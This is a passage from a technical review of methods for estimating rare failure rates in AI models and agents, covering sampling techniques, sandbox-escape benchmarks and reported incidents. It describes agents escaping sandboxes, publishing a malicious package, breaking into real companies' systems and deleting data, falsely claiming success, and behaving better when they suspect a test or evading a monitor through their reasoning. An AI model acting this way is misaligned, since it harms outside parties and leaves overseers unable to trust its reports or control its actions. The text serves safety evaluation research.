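Suppose the logarithm of each token's ratio has a standard deviation of about 0.05, independently of the others. Over 100 tokens, the standard deviation of the sum grows to 0.05 × √100 = 0.5, so weights typically differ by a factor of about 1.6. Over 10,000 tokens, which is not long for an agent, it grows to 5 and the factor is about 150. If the logarithms follow a bell curve, uneven weights multiply the number of runs needed by about e^0.25, or 1.3, for 100 tokens and by about e^25, or 70 billion, for 10,000.

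The results of an agent's tool calls don't add to the problem as long as the sandbox responds identically to both models, because the probabilities of those results cancel out of the ratio. Switching back to the original model early helps only if the dangerous outcome depends on something the agent does near the start. If the agent decides to escape in its 300th action, the altered model has to be choosing the actions around that point, and the tester may not know in advance where that is.

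### Reaching a rare event in stages

Splitting, also known as successive conditioning or subset simulation, replaces one rare event with a chain of less rare ones. If F₁, F₂, F₃ and F₄ are increasingly severe, and each can happen only if the previous one does, then

P(F₄) = P(F₁) × P(F₂ given F₁) × P(F₃ given F₂) × P(F₄ given F₃)

If each of the four factors is 0.1, their product is one in 10,000. With 1,000 runs at each stage, the relative error is about 9.5% for each factor and, if the runs are independent, about 19% for the product. Direct sampling would take about 280,000 runs to get the same relative error.

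Eshra and colleagues used this to measure how often their randomly generated strings of words made a model write 20,000 tokens or more. Each string comes from a list of 200 random numbers, so a small change to the numbers gives a related string. Their procedure is:

1. Run 1,000 random strings and keep the 100 with the longest replies. The shortest reply among these sets the first threshold.
2. Make small random changes to the numbers behind the kept strings and run the new strings. Accept a change only if the reply still passes the threshold, and otherwise keep the old string.
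3. After 900 new runs, take the top tenth of the enlarged set and raise the threshold.
4. Repeat until at least a tenth of the set reaches the target. Multiply the share that reaches it by 0.1 for each threshold passed on the way.

With Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, the successive thresholds were 878, 1,719 and 8,118 tokens. A tenth of the runs passed each threshold, and about a third of the last set reached the 20,000-token limit. The estimated rate is therefore 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335, or about 3.4 in 10,000, and it took 3,700 runs to measure. The GPT-5.4 estimate took only 1,900 runs because the behavior was much more common, at 1.3%. In nearly every GPT-5.4 reply that reached the limit, hidden reasoning had used up all the tokens, so the user would have received no text.

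This method needs only the model's replies, so it works through an ordinary paid interface. Eshra and colleagues checked it against direct sampling in four cases, and each time the average of five runs fell within the interval from direct sampling. They claim accuracy only for the range of probabilities in those checks. The new strings at each stage are derived from the ones that were kept, so they are not independent, and the real error will be larger than the simple calculation gives.

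Splitting needs a score that rises gradually on the way to the event. Reply length is ideal, because a reply of 8,000 tokens is closer to 20,000 than one of 800. It is much harder to tell from a refusal how close the model came to complying. *SCARCE* (2026), a proposal for adapting subset simulation to such cases, notes that no natural score exists for jailbreaks among a large population of mostly harmless users. For an agent that escapes, the score might be based on stages such as finding a password, using it and reaching an outside server, but an agent that escapes by a route the tester didn't think of would skip them.

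#### Splitting a reply while the model writes it

In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) resample unfinished replies to a single prompt instead of varying the prompt. They start many replies, pause them at intervals and sort the unfinished texts into groups by how likely each seems to end in the event. They then copy texts in promising groups and drop some from crowded ones, keeping each group's total weight the same.

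Suppose 100 unfinished replies each have a weight of 0.01, and two of them look more likely than the rest to end harmfully. The tester continues 50 copies drawn from those two, which split the pair's total weight of 0.02, and 50 drawn from the other 98, which split the remaining 0.98. If five copies from the first group end harmfully and none from the second do, the estimated probability of a harmful reply is 5 × 0.02/50, or 0.002.

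Every token comes from the original model, so the method avoids likelihood ratios, which can become unstable. Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is correct on average however the texts are grouped. They can also redefine the event afterward and reuse the same replies, whereas an altered model built for one definition may fail for another. But if the sorting signal is poor, the method can lose its advantage over direct sampling. They take the signal from the model's internal activations, so their version needs the same kind of access as steering.

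Splitting an agent's run would be harder because the tester has to copy the sandbox as well as the text. This is possible for a virtual machine that the tester can save and restore, but not for a website the agent has already changed.

### Tilting toward the tail

Statistical physicists study rare events such as a liquid freezing, and Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, applied their methods to text. They use no thresholds. If s(x) is a score for reply x, they sample from a tilted version of the model's distribution,

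P_λ(x) = P(x) e^(λs(x)) / Z(λ)

where a larger λ favors higher scores and Z(λ) makes the probabilities add up to 1.

The researchers can't sample directly from the tilted distribution, so they take a reply, cut it at some point and have the model rewrite the rest. They then accept or reject the new version using a rule that makes each text appear, over many edits, as often as it would under the tilted distribution. They repeat this while raising λ in steps and combine all the samples to recover the original probabilities.

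The test model was TinyStories-8M, which has 8 million parameters and writes simple children's stories. The rare behavior was hard-to-read text, as scored by a standard formula based on word and sentence length. With about 400 million generated tokens for each method, tilting estimated probabilities orders of magnitude lower than direct sampling could. It also produced examples of the rare text. In one, a character's name turned into "ru" repeated more than 50 times, which scores as very difficult because the formula counts it as one very long word.

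The main danger is that the editing process hasn't run long enough. When Dorman and colleagues doubled the number of edits, some estimates in the tail changed by nearly their full size, and they trust those only to the right order of magnitude. Small edits may also never reach replies that are very different from the current one. Yang and colleagues tried the method on their own events and report that it found none of those with probabilities below about one in 100,000. Dorman and colleagues say that if a behavior is usually absent altogether, testers need to construct a smooth score that tracks it, as splitting also requires. The basic method doesn't need access to the model's internals, but the tester must be able to have the model continue a partial reply.

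### Extrapolating from a less safe model

Developers usually have versions of a model from before its safety training was complete, and these misbehave more often. A method called logit-path extrapolation blends the token scores of the safe model and a less safe one:

blended score = α × (safe model's score) + (1 − α) × (less safe model's score)

At α = 1 the blend is the safe model. In tests of harmful requests on the small model Qwen3-4B, once the compliance rate was below about 50%, its logarithm fell roughly in a straight line as α rose. A tester can therefore measure the rate at lower values of α, where it is higher, and extend the line to α = 1. If the blend complies 10% of the time at α = 0.5, 1% at 0.7 and 0.1% at 0.9, the estimate at α = 1 is about 0.03%.

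This method needed up to 30 times fewer runs than direct sampling in a test on requests that Qwen3-4B had refused 100 times in a row. The task was to separate requests the model would answer at least once in 100,000 attempts from those it would not. The test didn't measure the accuracy of the estimated rates, and a method can rank requests well while underestimating every rate. The method also outperformed importance sampling in this test, but the altered model used for importance sampling was just the version without refusals, lacking the mixing, switching and tuning that Angell and colleagues use to even out the weights.

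Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, developed this idea further and checked the rates themselves. Their first example is a version of Qwen3-8B that they fine-tuned to write safer code. The model must write code that compares two secret tokens without its running time revealing anything about them. It fails if it writes a plain equality test, which can leak this information.

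*Amplify.* For each possible next token, they calculate how much the fine-tuning changed its log-probability, then apply the change in reverse:

log P_α = log P_base + α × (log P_base − log P_tuned) − log Z_α

where Z_α again makes the probabilities add up to 1. Setting α = −1 gives the fine-tuned model and α = 0 gives the base model. Values above 0 go beyond the base model, undoing training that never happened, and the failure becomes common.

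Measuring too close to the base model leaves few failures to count, while measuring too far away reaches the region where nearly every run fails and the line bends. To find a good point in between, researchers measure how far the output distribution has moved from the base model's at each α. This takes many runs but no judging, which helps when judging uses the most resources.

They estimate the line's height and slope from 1,024 judged runs, all at the chosen point. The share of runs that fail gives the height. For the slope, they calculate how quickly the probability of each failed output would change with α, then average over the failures.

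In the example, 124 of the 1,024 runs failed at α = 4.5, or 12.1%. If the slope there were 1.5, the rate for the fine-tuned model, 5.5 units away, would be 0.121 × e^(−1.5 × 5.5), or about 3 in 100,000. The distance makes the result sensitive to the slope. A slope of 1.4 would give a rate about 1.7 times as high.

Across 41 test rates, 37 estimates fell within a factor of three of a direct count, including some for failures that occur only a few times in 100,000 runs. Reichherzer and colleagues also compared extrapolation with importance sampling. On short pieces of code, where each failure takes a single form, importance sampling with a tuned altered model was slightly more accurate, with a typical error of 1.19-fold against 1.36-fold, but it needed about four times as many judged runs. On whole functions, which can fail in several ways, the result depended on whether the altered model failed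 in the same ways as the original. The table gives four of the 12 cases, with each estimate divided by the direct count, so 1 is perfect:

| Share of the original's failures also seen in the altered model | Directly counted rate | Extrapolation | Reweighting the same runs | Reweighting with a tuned altered model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.2 in 10,000 | 1.31 | 0.013 | 0.016 |
| 0% | 1.0 in 10,000 | 0.86 | 11 | 0.39 |
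| 12% | 0.8 in 10,000 | 0.12 | 0.041 | 0.055 |
| 90% | 39 in 10,000 | 5.03 | 1.32 | 1.55 |

The first two rows show both errors from the numerical example. In the first, reweighting missed the original's usual failures and came out about 77 times too low. In the second, one rare failure with a huge weight pushed the estimate to 11 times the count, which is itself uncertain because it rests on only five failures. A tester can't use the first column to decide which method to trust, because filling it in requires the large direct test that these methods are meant to replace. But a large gap between the two kinds of estimate from the same runs is at least a warning.

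Extrapolation can still work when the altered model fails in unusual ways, but only if the line stays straight, which the theory doesn't guarantee. Its estimate was about eight times too low in the third row and five times too high in the fourth. The method also requires the full token probabilities of two related models and a fine-tuning step that changed the behavior. So far the evidence comes from short pieces of code written by one model.

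### Estimating a rate without finding an example

All these methods need some model to produce the dangerous behavior, even if it is an altered one. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on the theory of keeping AI systems safe, began looking for alternatives before most of these methods existed. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compared four methods for estimating how often a model picks one particular token. In its deliberately simple setting, the model always picks its highest-scoring next token, and the randomness comes from the prompt, whose tokens are drawn independently.

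The experiments used small models with one, two or four layers and eight kinds of random prompt, such as strings of English words or fragments of Python code. Running about 4.3 billion prompts of each kind showed how often the models produced each token. The target tokens had rates between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each method was then limited to about 65,000 model calls, too few for direct sampling to find most of the targets even once.

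Two of the methods use importance sampling on the prompts:

- *Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling* makes each prompt token more or less common according to how much it raises the target's score, treating the positions separately.
- *Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling* changes one token of a prompt at a time in a random walk that favors prompts with a high score for the target. It can pick up combinations of tokens that matter only together.

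The other two fit a distribution to the model's internal activations or token scores on ordinary prompts and extend it into the tail:

- *Quadratic Logit Decomposition* splits the model's final activations into two uncorrelated parts and assumes that they are independent. Pairing every first part with every second part turns n real samples into n² artificial ones, so 65,000 samples become about 4 billion.
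- *Gaussian Logit Difference* fits a bell curve to the gap between the target's score and the highest score, then calculates how often the gap would close.

Both importance-sampling methods beat Quadratic Logit Decomposition, which beat Gaussian Logit Difference. Gaussian Logit Difference was barely better than giving every token the same estimate. The independent-token method did best on the smaller models and the random walk on the larger ones, probably because larger models respond more to combinations of tokens. Before scoring, Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true rates of other tokens. A tester who doesn't know any true rates couldn't make this adjustment, so the scores are better for ranking the methods than for predicting their accuracy in use.

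ARC still prefers to estimate the probability without searching for bad prompts, even though this approach performed worse than search, because a search fails when the prompts are too hard to find. ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* gives the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a standard function that scrambles its input. It isn't feasible to find an input that gives a chosen output, but we can estimate how often that output occurs by treating the outputs as random.

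ARC's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* applies the argument to a model that plans to cause harm later but behaves well in training because it suspects it is being tested. Such a model might mistake a test for real use so rarely that no search would find an example. ARC hopes to find the internal structure that would produce the harm and calculate how often it would activate. If a catastrophic action required 20 internal features to be active at once, and each were active 1% of the time, multiplying these rates would give an estimate of (1/100)^20, or 10^(−40), without anyone having to find a prompt that triggers the action.

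That calculation holds only if the features are independent. If the same cause switched on all 20, the rate could be as high as 1%. We should expect a shared cause in a model that acts on a plan, so a useful method would have to detect it. ARC also assumes a program that reliably recognizes catastrophic actions, which it says it doesn't know how to build.

ARC acknowledged in 2024 that its approach had not beaten importance sampling. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes later algorithms that track the distribution of activations mathematically through a network and can outperform direct sampling, including on rare events. Those results are for untrained networks with random parameters, which have not yet learned any behavior that a safety test would look for.

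## How often do agents exploit or escape when a test is repeated?

Researchers developed most rare-event methods on single replies or short pieces of code, so the evidence on agents comes mainly from simply repeating the same test. The budget for testing an agent depends on both the number of runs and the number of steps in each. A step is one action by the agent, such as a command, together with its result.

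### Runs and steps

Suppose that at each step an agent has a probability h of doing something dangerous, if it hasn't done so already. This is the *step hazard*. If h stays constant, a run of T steps shows the behavior with probability

P(event in a run) = 1 − (1 − h)^T

If h is one in 10,000 per step, the chance that the behavior appears at least once is 1.0% in a run of 100 steps, 9.5% in 1,000 steps and 63% in 10,000. An agent's per-run probability is therefore hard to interpret without the run's length. For n runs the exponent becomes nT, so only the total number of steps matters, and a thousand runs of 100 steps would be as likely to reveal the behavior as 100 runs of 1,000 steps.

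Real agents break this formula because what they do at one step affects what they do later, so the hazard changes during a run.

Suppose an agent tries only legitimate approaches for its first 500 steps and, once those have failed, has a one-in-500 chance of exploiting or escaping at each step. A thousand runs of 100 steps would never show the behavior, while 100 runs of 1,000 steps, the same total number of steps, would show it in about 63 runs.

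The hazard can also fall during a run. It drops to zero if the agent gives up, and an agent that settles on a hopeless plan may repeat it until the run ends. In those cases, extra runs are more useful than longer ones.

### Escaping on instruction

*Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) introduces SandboxEscapeBench, which measures whether agents can break out of a sandbox when told to. Most of the researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models.

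The sandboxes under test are containers, which isolate programs but share the core of the host's operating system. The researchers put each container inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system, to keep escapes harmless. They hid a secret string, called a flag, among the virtual machine's files. An agent that reads the flag has left the container but is still inside the virtual machine.

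Each of the 18 tasks contains a known weakness, such as a careless configuration or an unpatched flaw in the operating system. The agent can run commands and is told to escape, but it must find the weakness itself. Each model attempted each task five times, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

| Model | Runs that escaped | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50% | 40% to 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 49% | 39% to 59% |
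| GPT-5.2 | 27% | 19% to 37% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18% | 11% to 27% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 16% | 9% to 24% |

The large models usually escaped on tasks that would take a security professional less than about 30 minutes. GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 each escaped in 40% of runs at the third of five difficulty levels, and no model escaped at the top two. The lack of escapes at those levels is weak evidence about any particular task, because five failed attempts rule out only per-run escape probabilities above 45%.

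GPT-5.2 did much worse than the older GPT-5. Marchand and colleagues suggest that changes in training may have weakened its skills as an agent. Unwillingness may also have contributed, since 46% of its runs contained language resembling a refusal. In 92% of its failed runs, GPT-5.2 stopped using its tools before the budget ran out, so a larger budget would not have helped. Opus 4.5 never stopped early.

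A program judged these tests by checking for the exact flag. This mattered because DeepSeek-R1 falsely claimed success in 87% of its failed runs. An agent can still pass an exact check without using the skill being tested. During development, agents found four routes to the flag that the designers hadn't intended, including default login credentials left in the virtual machine. The researchers closed these routes and read the transcripts of successful runs to look for others.

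Success rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of the token budget. Many runs cost about $1, so an attacker could afford many retries and longer attempts. Marchand and colleagues warn that this smooth trend averages over many weaknesses, and that finding no escapes at one budget does not rule out an escape at a larger one.

Telling the agents what the weakness was helped both GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 a great deal when they had fewer than 100,000 tokens, which suggests that they spent much of their early effort finding it. With larger token budgets, the hint still roughly doubled Opus 4.5's success on hard tasks but made little difference to GPT-5.

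When AISI summarized the first results, it expected more advanced models to be able to exploit harder weaknesses. About two months after the benchmark's publication, Claude Mythos Preview had escaped at least once on every task. It had 100 million tokens per run, 40 times the original budget, so the comparison with earlier models can't separate the effect of a better model from that of longer runs. The researchers compare its 100% with 56% for Opus 4.5, although the table gives 49%. The 56% is probably the share of tasks that Opus 4.5 solved at least once in five attempts, since 10 of 18 tasks is 56%.

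Mythos Preview still failed in 14 runs, each time after crashing its own sandbox while attempting an exploit. Crashes also accounted for 47% to 65% of the failures of the three other new models with reported figures. Success on the hardest tasks leveled off at large budgets, but the crashes make it impossible to tell whether the models had reached the limit of their ability.

The median crash came only 11% of the way through the transcript, so the risk seems to be concentrated at the point where an agent first tries a destructive exploit. Marchand and colleagues describe crashes as a small risk at each step that becomes noticeable over very long runs, but a small constant risk would spread the crashes fairly evenly over a run.

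### Temptation without instructions

Anthropic's Siren tests whether an agent will leave its sandbox when nobody has told it to. The agent gets a routine task in a deliberately weakened sandbox, with something outside that would help it finish (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026, *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*). Recent Claude models reached outside the sandbox in a fifth to a third of cases.

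Siren has 26 kinds of weakened sandbox and more than 1,700 scenarios, according to *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026). The bait can be a file, a login credential or a simulated internet service. Some prompts stress urgency or tell the agent to search thoroughly, but none authorizes it to leave the sandbox. A hardened outer sandbox surrounds the weak one, as in SandboxEscapeBench, and the models run without the safeguards that protect Anthropic's products.

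Anthropic distinguishes between trying to reach outside the boundary, using what is there, and using it without a reasonable claim to authorization. It counts only the last as misaligned use. The rate of misaligned use was 25.8% for Mythos 5, 12.7% for Mythos 5.1, and 0.6% to 1.6% for Mythos 5.2 and the Claude 5.5 models. These newest models still reached outside the boundary, or tried to, in 21% to 32% of scenarios. For them, counting every attempt would therefore give a rate at least 13 times as high as counting only misaligned use.

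When the system prompt described the sandbox and its limits and instructed the agent to stop and report if it lacked permission, attempts to reach outside the sandbox fell by 68% to 96%. For the newest models, they fell to about 2% or less. Anthropic also tried a tool for reporting holes in the sandbox and an automatic check on each action before it runs. With all three measures, misaligned use fell to 0.1% for Mythos 5 and to zero for the other five models.

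If each of 1,700 scenarios ran once, zero cases of the behavior would give a 95% upper bound of about 0.18% on its rate. The real bound is probably higher because the scenarios use only 26 sandbox designs, and results from the same design are likely to be correlated. Anthropic cautions that Siren's rates do not estimate how often agents would do this in real use, where the bait is usually absent.

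### Four incidents during real tests

In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test and reached the systems of the AI platform Hugging Face, Anthropic searched its own records for similar cases. It reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude could have had internet access and found three incidents, involving six runs (Anthropic, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). A fourth incident, involving one run, became known in August.

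All four happened in "capture-the-flag" exercises, in which an agent has to break into a fictional organization's computers and retrieve a flag. The same outside partner built all the exercises. The prompts said that the agents had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave them access. None of the prompts listed which systems the agents were allowed to attack. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), each run took roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work.

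In the most worrying incident, Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry from which most Python software is installed. It had read that the fictional target would install a package with that name. The agent reached the real internet by its 30th action and had settled on the plan by its 69th, but it needed an account. It spent more than 1,300 further actions trying email providers, looking for a phone number and briefly trying to find money to pay for one. PyPI removed the package within an hour, but 15 real systems had already installed it. One belonged to a security company, whose credentials leaked to the agent, which used them to enter the company's live database.

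In the second incident, Opus 4.7 attempted the same exercise four times. The exercise's fictional target had nearly the same name as a real company. In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, the agent worked on its assigned target for about 1,800 actions without success, then found the real company's website, broke in, downloaded user data and deleted an account. In all four runs, the model identified the system as real at some point in its written reasoning, but it never stopped for that reason.

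An unreleased research model caused the third incident. Its assigned target shut down automatically after 24 hours, and the model went looking for it. The model tested whether its internet access was real, wrongly concluded that it was connected to a replica, and scanned about 9,000 possible targets. It broke into one company's systems, then recognized the company's name and stopped.

The fourth, from January 2026, involved an early version of Opus 4.6. The agent accidentally made its own target unreachable and tried to end the task, but a fault in the test software prevented this. It tried to give up seven more times. Between these attempts, it broke into an outside organization's machine, collected more credentials and read one person's private information. The run ended when the agent ran out of tokens.

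These histories show how misleading it can be to assume that every step carries the same risk. A limit of 1,000 actions would have ended the closely studied Opus 4.7 run long before the agent found the real company. The same limit would have stopped Mythos 5 before it published anything, though its transcript would already have shown it trying to.

Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. The exact 95% interval is one in 64,000 to one in 10,800, but it assumes the runs were independent. In four of the six, agents attacked the same company in the same exercise. The count was also incomplete, because the first search missed the set of transcripts that contained the fourth incident.

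Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many tests unrelated to security. A first scan flagged 9.2 million for review by Claude, which found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity. Seven runs in 481 million is about one in 69 million, roughly 3,000 times lower than the first rate. Most of the added transcripts came from settings where such an incident was far less likely, so the lower rate isn't evidence that agents are safer in the exercises where the incidents happened.

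Automated review can also miss actions it should flag. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in the PyPI run because the model's written reasoning led it to conclude that nothing was real. When the researchers showed the monitor only the instructions, actions and results, it flagged about half of the actions.

### Rare overall, common in a rare situation

The incidents look like the rare states described at the start: an unusual condition of the environment, in which the behavior may be common. If a harmful action happens only in a particular situation, then

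P(harm) = P(situation) × P(harm given the situation)

A large scan estimates the left side. To estimate the last factor, testers have to recreate the situation and run it many times. Anthropic did this with a capture-the-flag task that had no solution within the permitted scope, on a simulated internet. In 150 runs, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action 82% of the time. Such actions included planting a malicious package, faking an identity and breaking into an outsider's system. A separate set of ordinary software tasks, which the agent could not complete without probing or breaking its sandbox, gave a quite different ordering of the models:

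| Model | Severely harmful action in the capture-the-flag task | Tried to leave the sandbox in software tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as the worst in both settings, but Sonnet 4.6 had the highest measured rate in the second. Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in a third of runs in one setting and never tried to leave the sandbox in the other, so no single number could describe how likely it is to break rules.

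If models acted harmfully in 82% of the runs where the dangerous situation behind the July incidents arose, the overall rate of one in 23,500 would mean that the situation arose in about one run in 19,000. This is only an illustration, since the six runs came from three different models. The overall rate also depends on how often the situation arises, so it can change without any change in the model. If the situation arose in one run in 100, a model like Mythos 5 would act harmfully in about 0.8% of runs, nearly 200 times as often.

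A large test made up of ordinary runs can miss behavior that a small test would find by recreating the right situation. If incidents occur in one of every 23,500 ordinary runs, a thousand such runs would have about a 4% chance of including one. Ten runs of the recreated situation would almost certainly catch Mythos 5, and would have a 98% chance of catching a model that acts harmfully a third of the time. However, it is hard to know which situation to recreate. Before the incidents, Anthropic had never tested models on a security exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within its scope.

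The 82% may be too high for a fixed environment because a second model ran the simulation and adapted it to draw out bad behavior. Anthropic also doesn't know how often the necessary conditions arise in practice. For comparison, AISI gave Mythos 5 a capture-the-flag task with internet access deliberately on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organizations in nine of the 43 runs (21%, with an exact interval of 10% to 36%). The tasks and definitions differ, so this rate can't be used to correct the 82%, but it confirms that the behavior was common under some real conditions.

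### Replaying a transcript from the middle

Repeating a 30-hour run from the start takes a lot of time and compute, and most repeats may never reach the action being studied. In *midpoint resampling*, the tester instead cuts a transcript at a chosen action, gives the model everything up to that point and lets it continue many times. The share of continuations that show the behavior estimates its probability given that history. In Anthropic's longer replays, another Claude model made up the results of the agent's actions, so they didn't affect any real system.

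The research model stopped after recognizing a real company, and in July Anthropic presented this as a sign that newer models might respond more appropriately. When researchers replayed the transcript from that moment, for up to ten actions each time, the model backed off in only 5.5% of replays, so its original decision to stop may have been luck.

How long such an agent would keep attacking depends on whether its decisions are independent. If every ten further actions carried a separate 5.5% chance of stopping, 57% of agents would still be attacking after 100 actions and 6% after 500. If each agent instead had a lasting disposition to stop or continue, about 94% might never stop. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth. The first calculation may also overstate how many agents would stop, because the 5.5% was measured just after the agent had seen strong evidence that its target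 was real. When the researchers made the company look fictional, the stopping rate fell to zero.

Other replays show that an agent's own recent actions can weaken the effect of an instruction. The researchers reminded Mythos 5 which systems were in scope shortly before it was due to take a harmful action. It stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder came immediately before the action, in 55% when one of its own turns came in between, and in 40% when three did. Without a reminder, it never stopped. Anthropic calls this a momentum effect. It contradicts a constant step hazard, because the same model with the same instruction becomes more likely to continue the longer it has already continued.

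Testers can also edit the history before replaying it to find out what the behavior depends on. Adding more evidence that the company was real made almost no difference for Opus 4.7, which acted against the company in 67% of replays, compared with 69% before. A notice on the company's system that access was forbidden cut the rate to 23%, and a clear prohibition from the operator cut it to zero.

Mythos 5 was harder to deter. When it was about to commit to the PyPI plan, stronger evidence that the internet was real led it to write that the target might be real in about 88% of replays, up from about 11%. It still acted outside its sandbox in about 45% of replays, as before. Only an explicit statement that the host was on the public internet stopped the original plan, and the agent then looked for a simulated place to upload the package in 22% of replays.

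Replaying a transcript from one point, even a thousand times, only shows how a model behaves after that particular history. Anthropic notes that taking more samples from the same actions adds little precision, because samples from one action are highly correlated. The starting transcript can matter more than the model. When the researchers had Opus 5 take the next turn at the decisive point of each of the first three incidents, it declined to proceed every time in the Mythos 5 transcript but almost never declined in the research model's. Opus 5 was also continuing another model's actions, which it might not have taken itself.

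### Models that suspect a test

More runs, longer runs and replays all measure behavior under test conditions. If a model acts differently because it suspects it is being tested, all three will give biased results.

peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, measured this directly on a task designed to tempt the model into cheating. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs. When a line at the start of the prompt stated that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behavior, it cheated in 7%. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days and used a single task, and peralice calls the findings tentative. But Fable 5.2 also had a cheating rate near zero on most of peralice's other trap-like tasks, then cheated on an ordinary programming benchmark whose scoring had exploitable flaws.

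Anthropic's own audits show that such awareness is becoming more common. Investigators with tools for reading a model's internal activity examined transcripts of Mythos 5.2, and a judge found that awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice in 43% of them, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), which reports these figures, criticizes the company for giving little or no indication of whether this awareness made the model look safer or more dangerous, or by how much.

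A model may behave better if it thinks someone is grading its conduct, but if it thinks its surroundings are fake, it may decide that nothing it does can hurt anyone. In Anthropic's capture-the-flag replication, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions only after stating that the environment was simulated. They were right, which makes it hard to know what they would do on a real network. During the July incidents, however, Mythos 5 and the research model wrongly concluded that a real network was simulated. Anthropic initially accepted the models' statements as their beliefs, but later concluded that it had relied on them too heavily. When separate copies of Mythos 5 saw each result from the PyPI run in isolation, they judged 79% to be probable signs of a real system, whereas the model had clearly done so for only about 1% during the run.

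This uncertainty affects how to read the fall in misaligned use on Siren from 25.8% to around 1%. Anthropic thinks training on boundaries may have helped but hasn't established the cause. It also allows that the newer models may be more cautious because they suspect a test, according to claudenews's commentary *When an agent can escape* (2026). XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes a similar dispute between AISI and Anthropic over whether the models that followed Mythos 5 behaved better because of improved training or because they recognized the evaluation.

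Suppose a model suspects a test in a share a of runs, and misbehaves at different rates depending on whether it does. The test then measures

measured rate = a × (rate when suspicious) + (1 − a) × (rate when not)

Suppose a model suspects it is being tested in 90% of test runs, and misbehaves in 0.5% of those runs and 5% of the others. The measured rate would average 0.95%. Increasing the number of runs from 1,000 to a million would cut the typical sampling error from about 0.3 percentage points to about 0.01, but the estimate would still settle on 0.95%. In real use, where the model might almost never suspect a test, the rate would be close to 5%.

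Testers can get some idea of the size of this error by deliberately changing how much the model suspects a test, as peralice did, and comparing the results. But the comparison has no guaranteed baseline, because Fable 5.2 may already have suspected a test in many of the runs without the added line. In that case, even its 34% cheating rate would be too low an estimate of how often it cheats when it believes the situation is real.

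## What changes when test runs can affect one another?

Most of the calculations so far have treated runs as independent. Runs have a *common cause* when something they share, such as a broken task or a misconfigured network, changes many of their results at once, which makes a large test less informative than its size suggests. *Contagion* occurs when one run leaves behind something that another run uses, such as a password or a message, so one rare discovery can lead to thousands of dangerous runs.

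### How much information correlated runs carry

Suppose a test has n tasks with m runs of each, and the results of any two runs of the same task have a correlation of ρ. If a single result has variance v, the total for one task has variance

mv + m(m − 1)ρv = mv × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

With independent runs it would be just mv. The factor in brackets is called the design effect. Dividing the number of runs by it gives the effective sample size, which is the number of independent runs that would measure the average rate equally well:

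effective runs = nm / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

*Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) applies this formula to repeated coding tasks, and Kaur's discount for prompts written from the same template also follows from it. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) recommends estimating ρ for agent benchmarks by splitting the variation in results into variation between tasks and variation between runs of the same task. ρ is higher when more of the variation is between tasks.

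The table shows the effective sample size for 100 tasks:

| Runs per task | Total runs | ρ = 0.01 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 917 | 526 | 100 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 5,025 | 917 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 100,000 | 9,099 | 991 | 100 |

As m grows, the effective size approaches n/ρ, so with ρ = 0.1, 100 tasks can't give more than 1,000 effective runs, however often each is repeated. The last column is the rare-prompt case from the start, where running 100 prompts 1,000 times each gives only 100 effective runs. This loss applies to conclusions about tasks in general, but repeating one task still gives an increasingly precise rate for that task.

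If all 100,000 runs in the bottom row are clean, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.003% on the failure rate. With ρ = 0.1, the bound is about 0.3%, or 100 times higher. The tester can't determine which bound to use from the clean runs, because estimating ρ requires some variation in the results.

Repeated verdicts from a judge on the same item have the same problem, because a judge that misreads a transcript once will probably misread it again. Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, had seven language models judge whether answers matched a reference, ten times per item. On the set where half the answers were right, the correlation between verdicts on the same item ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, so ten verdicts gave only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones.

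### A shared fault

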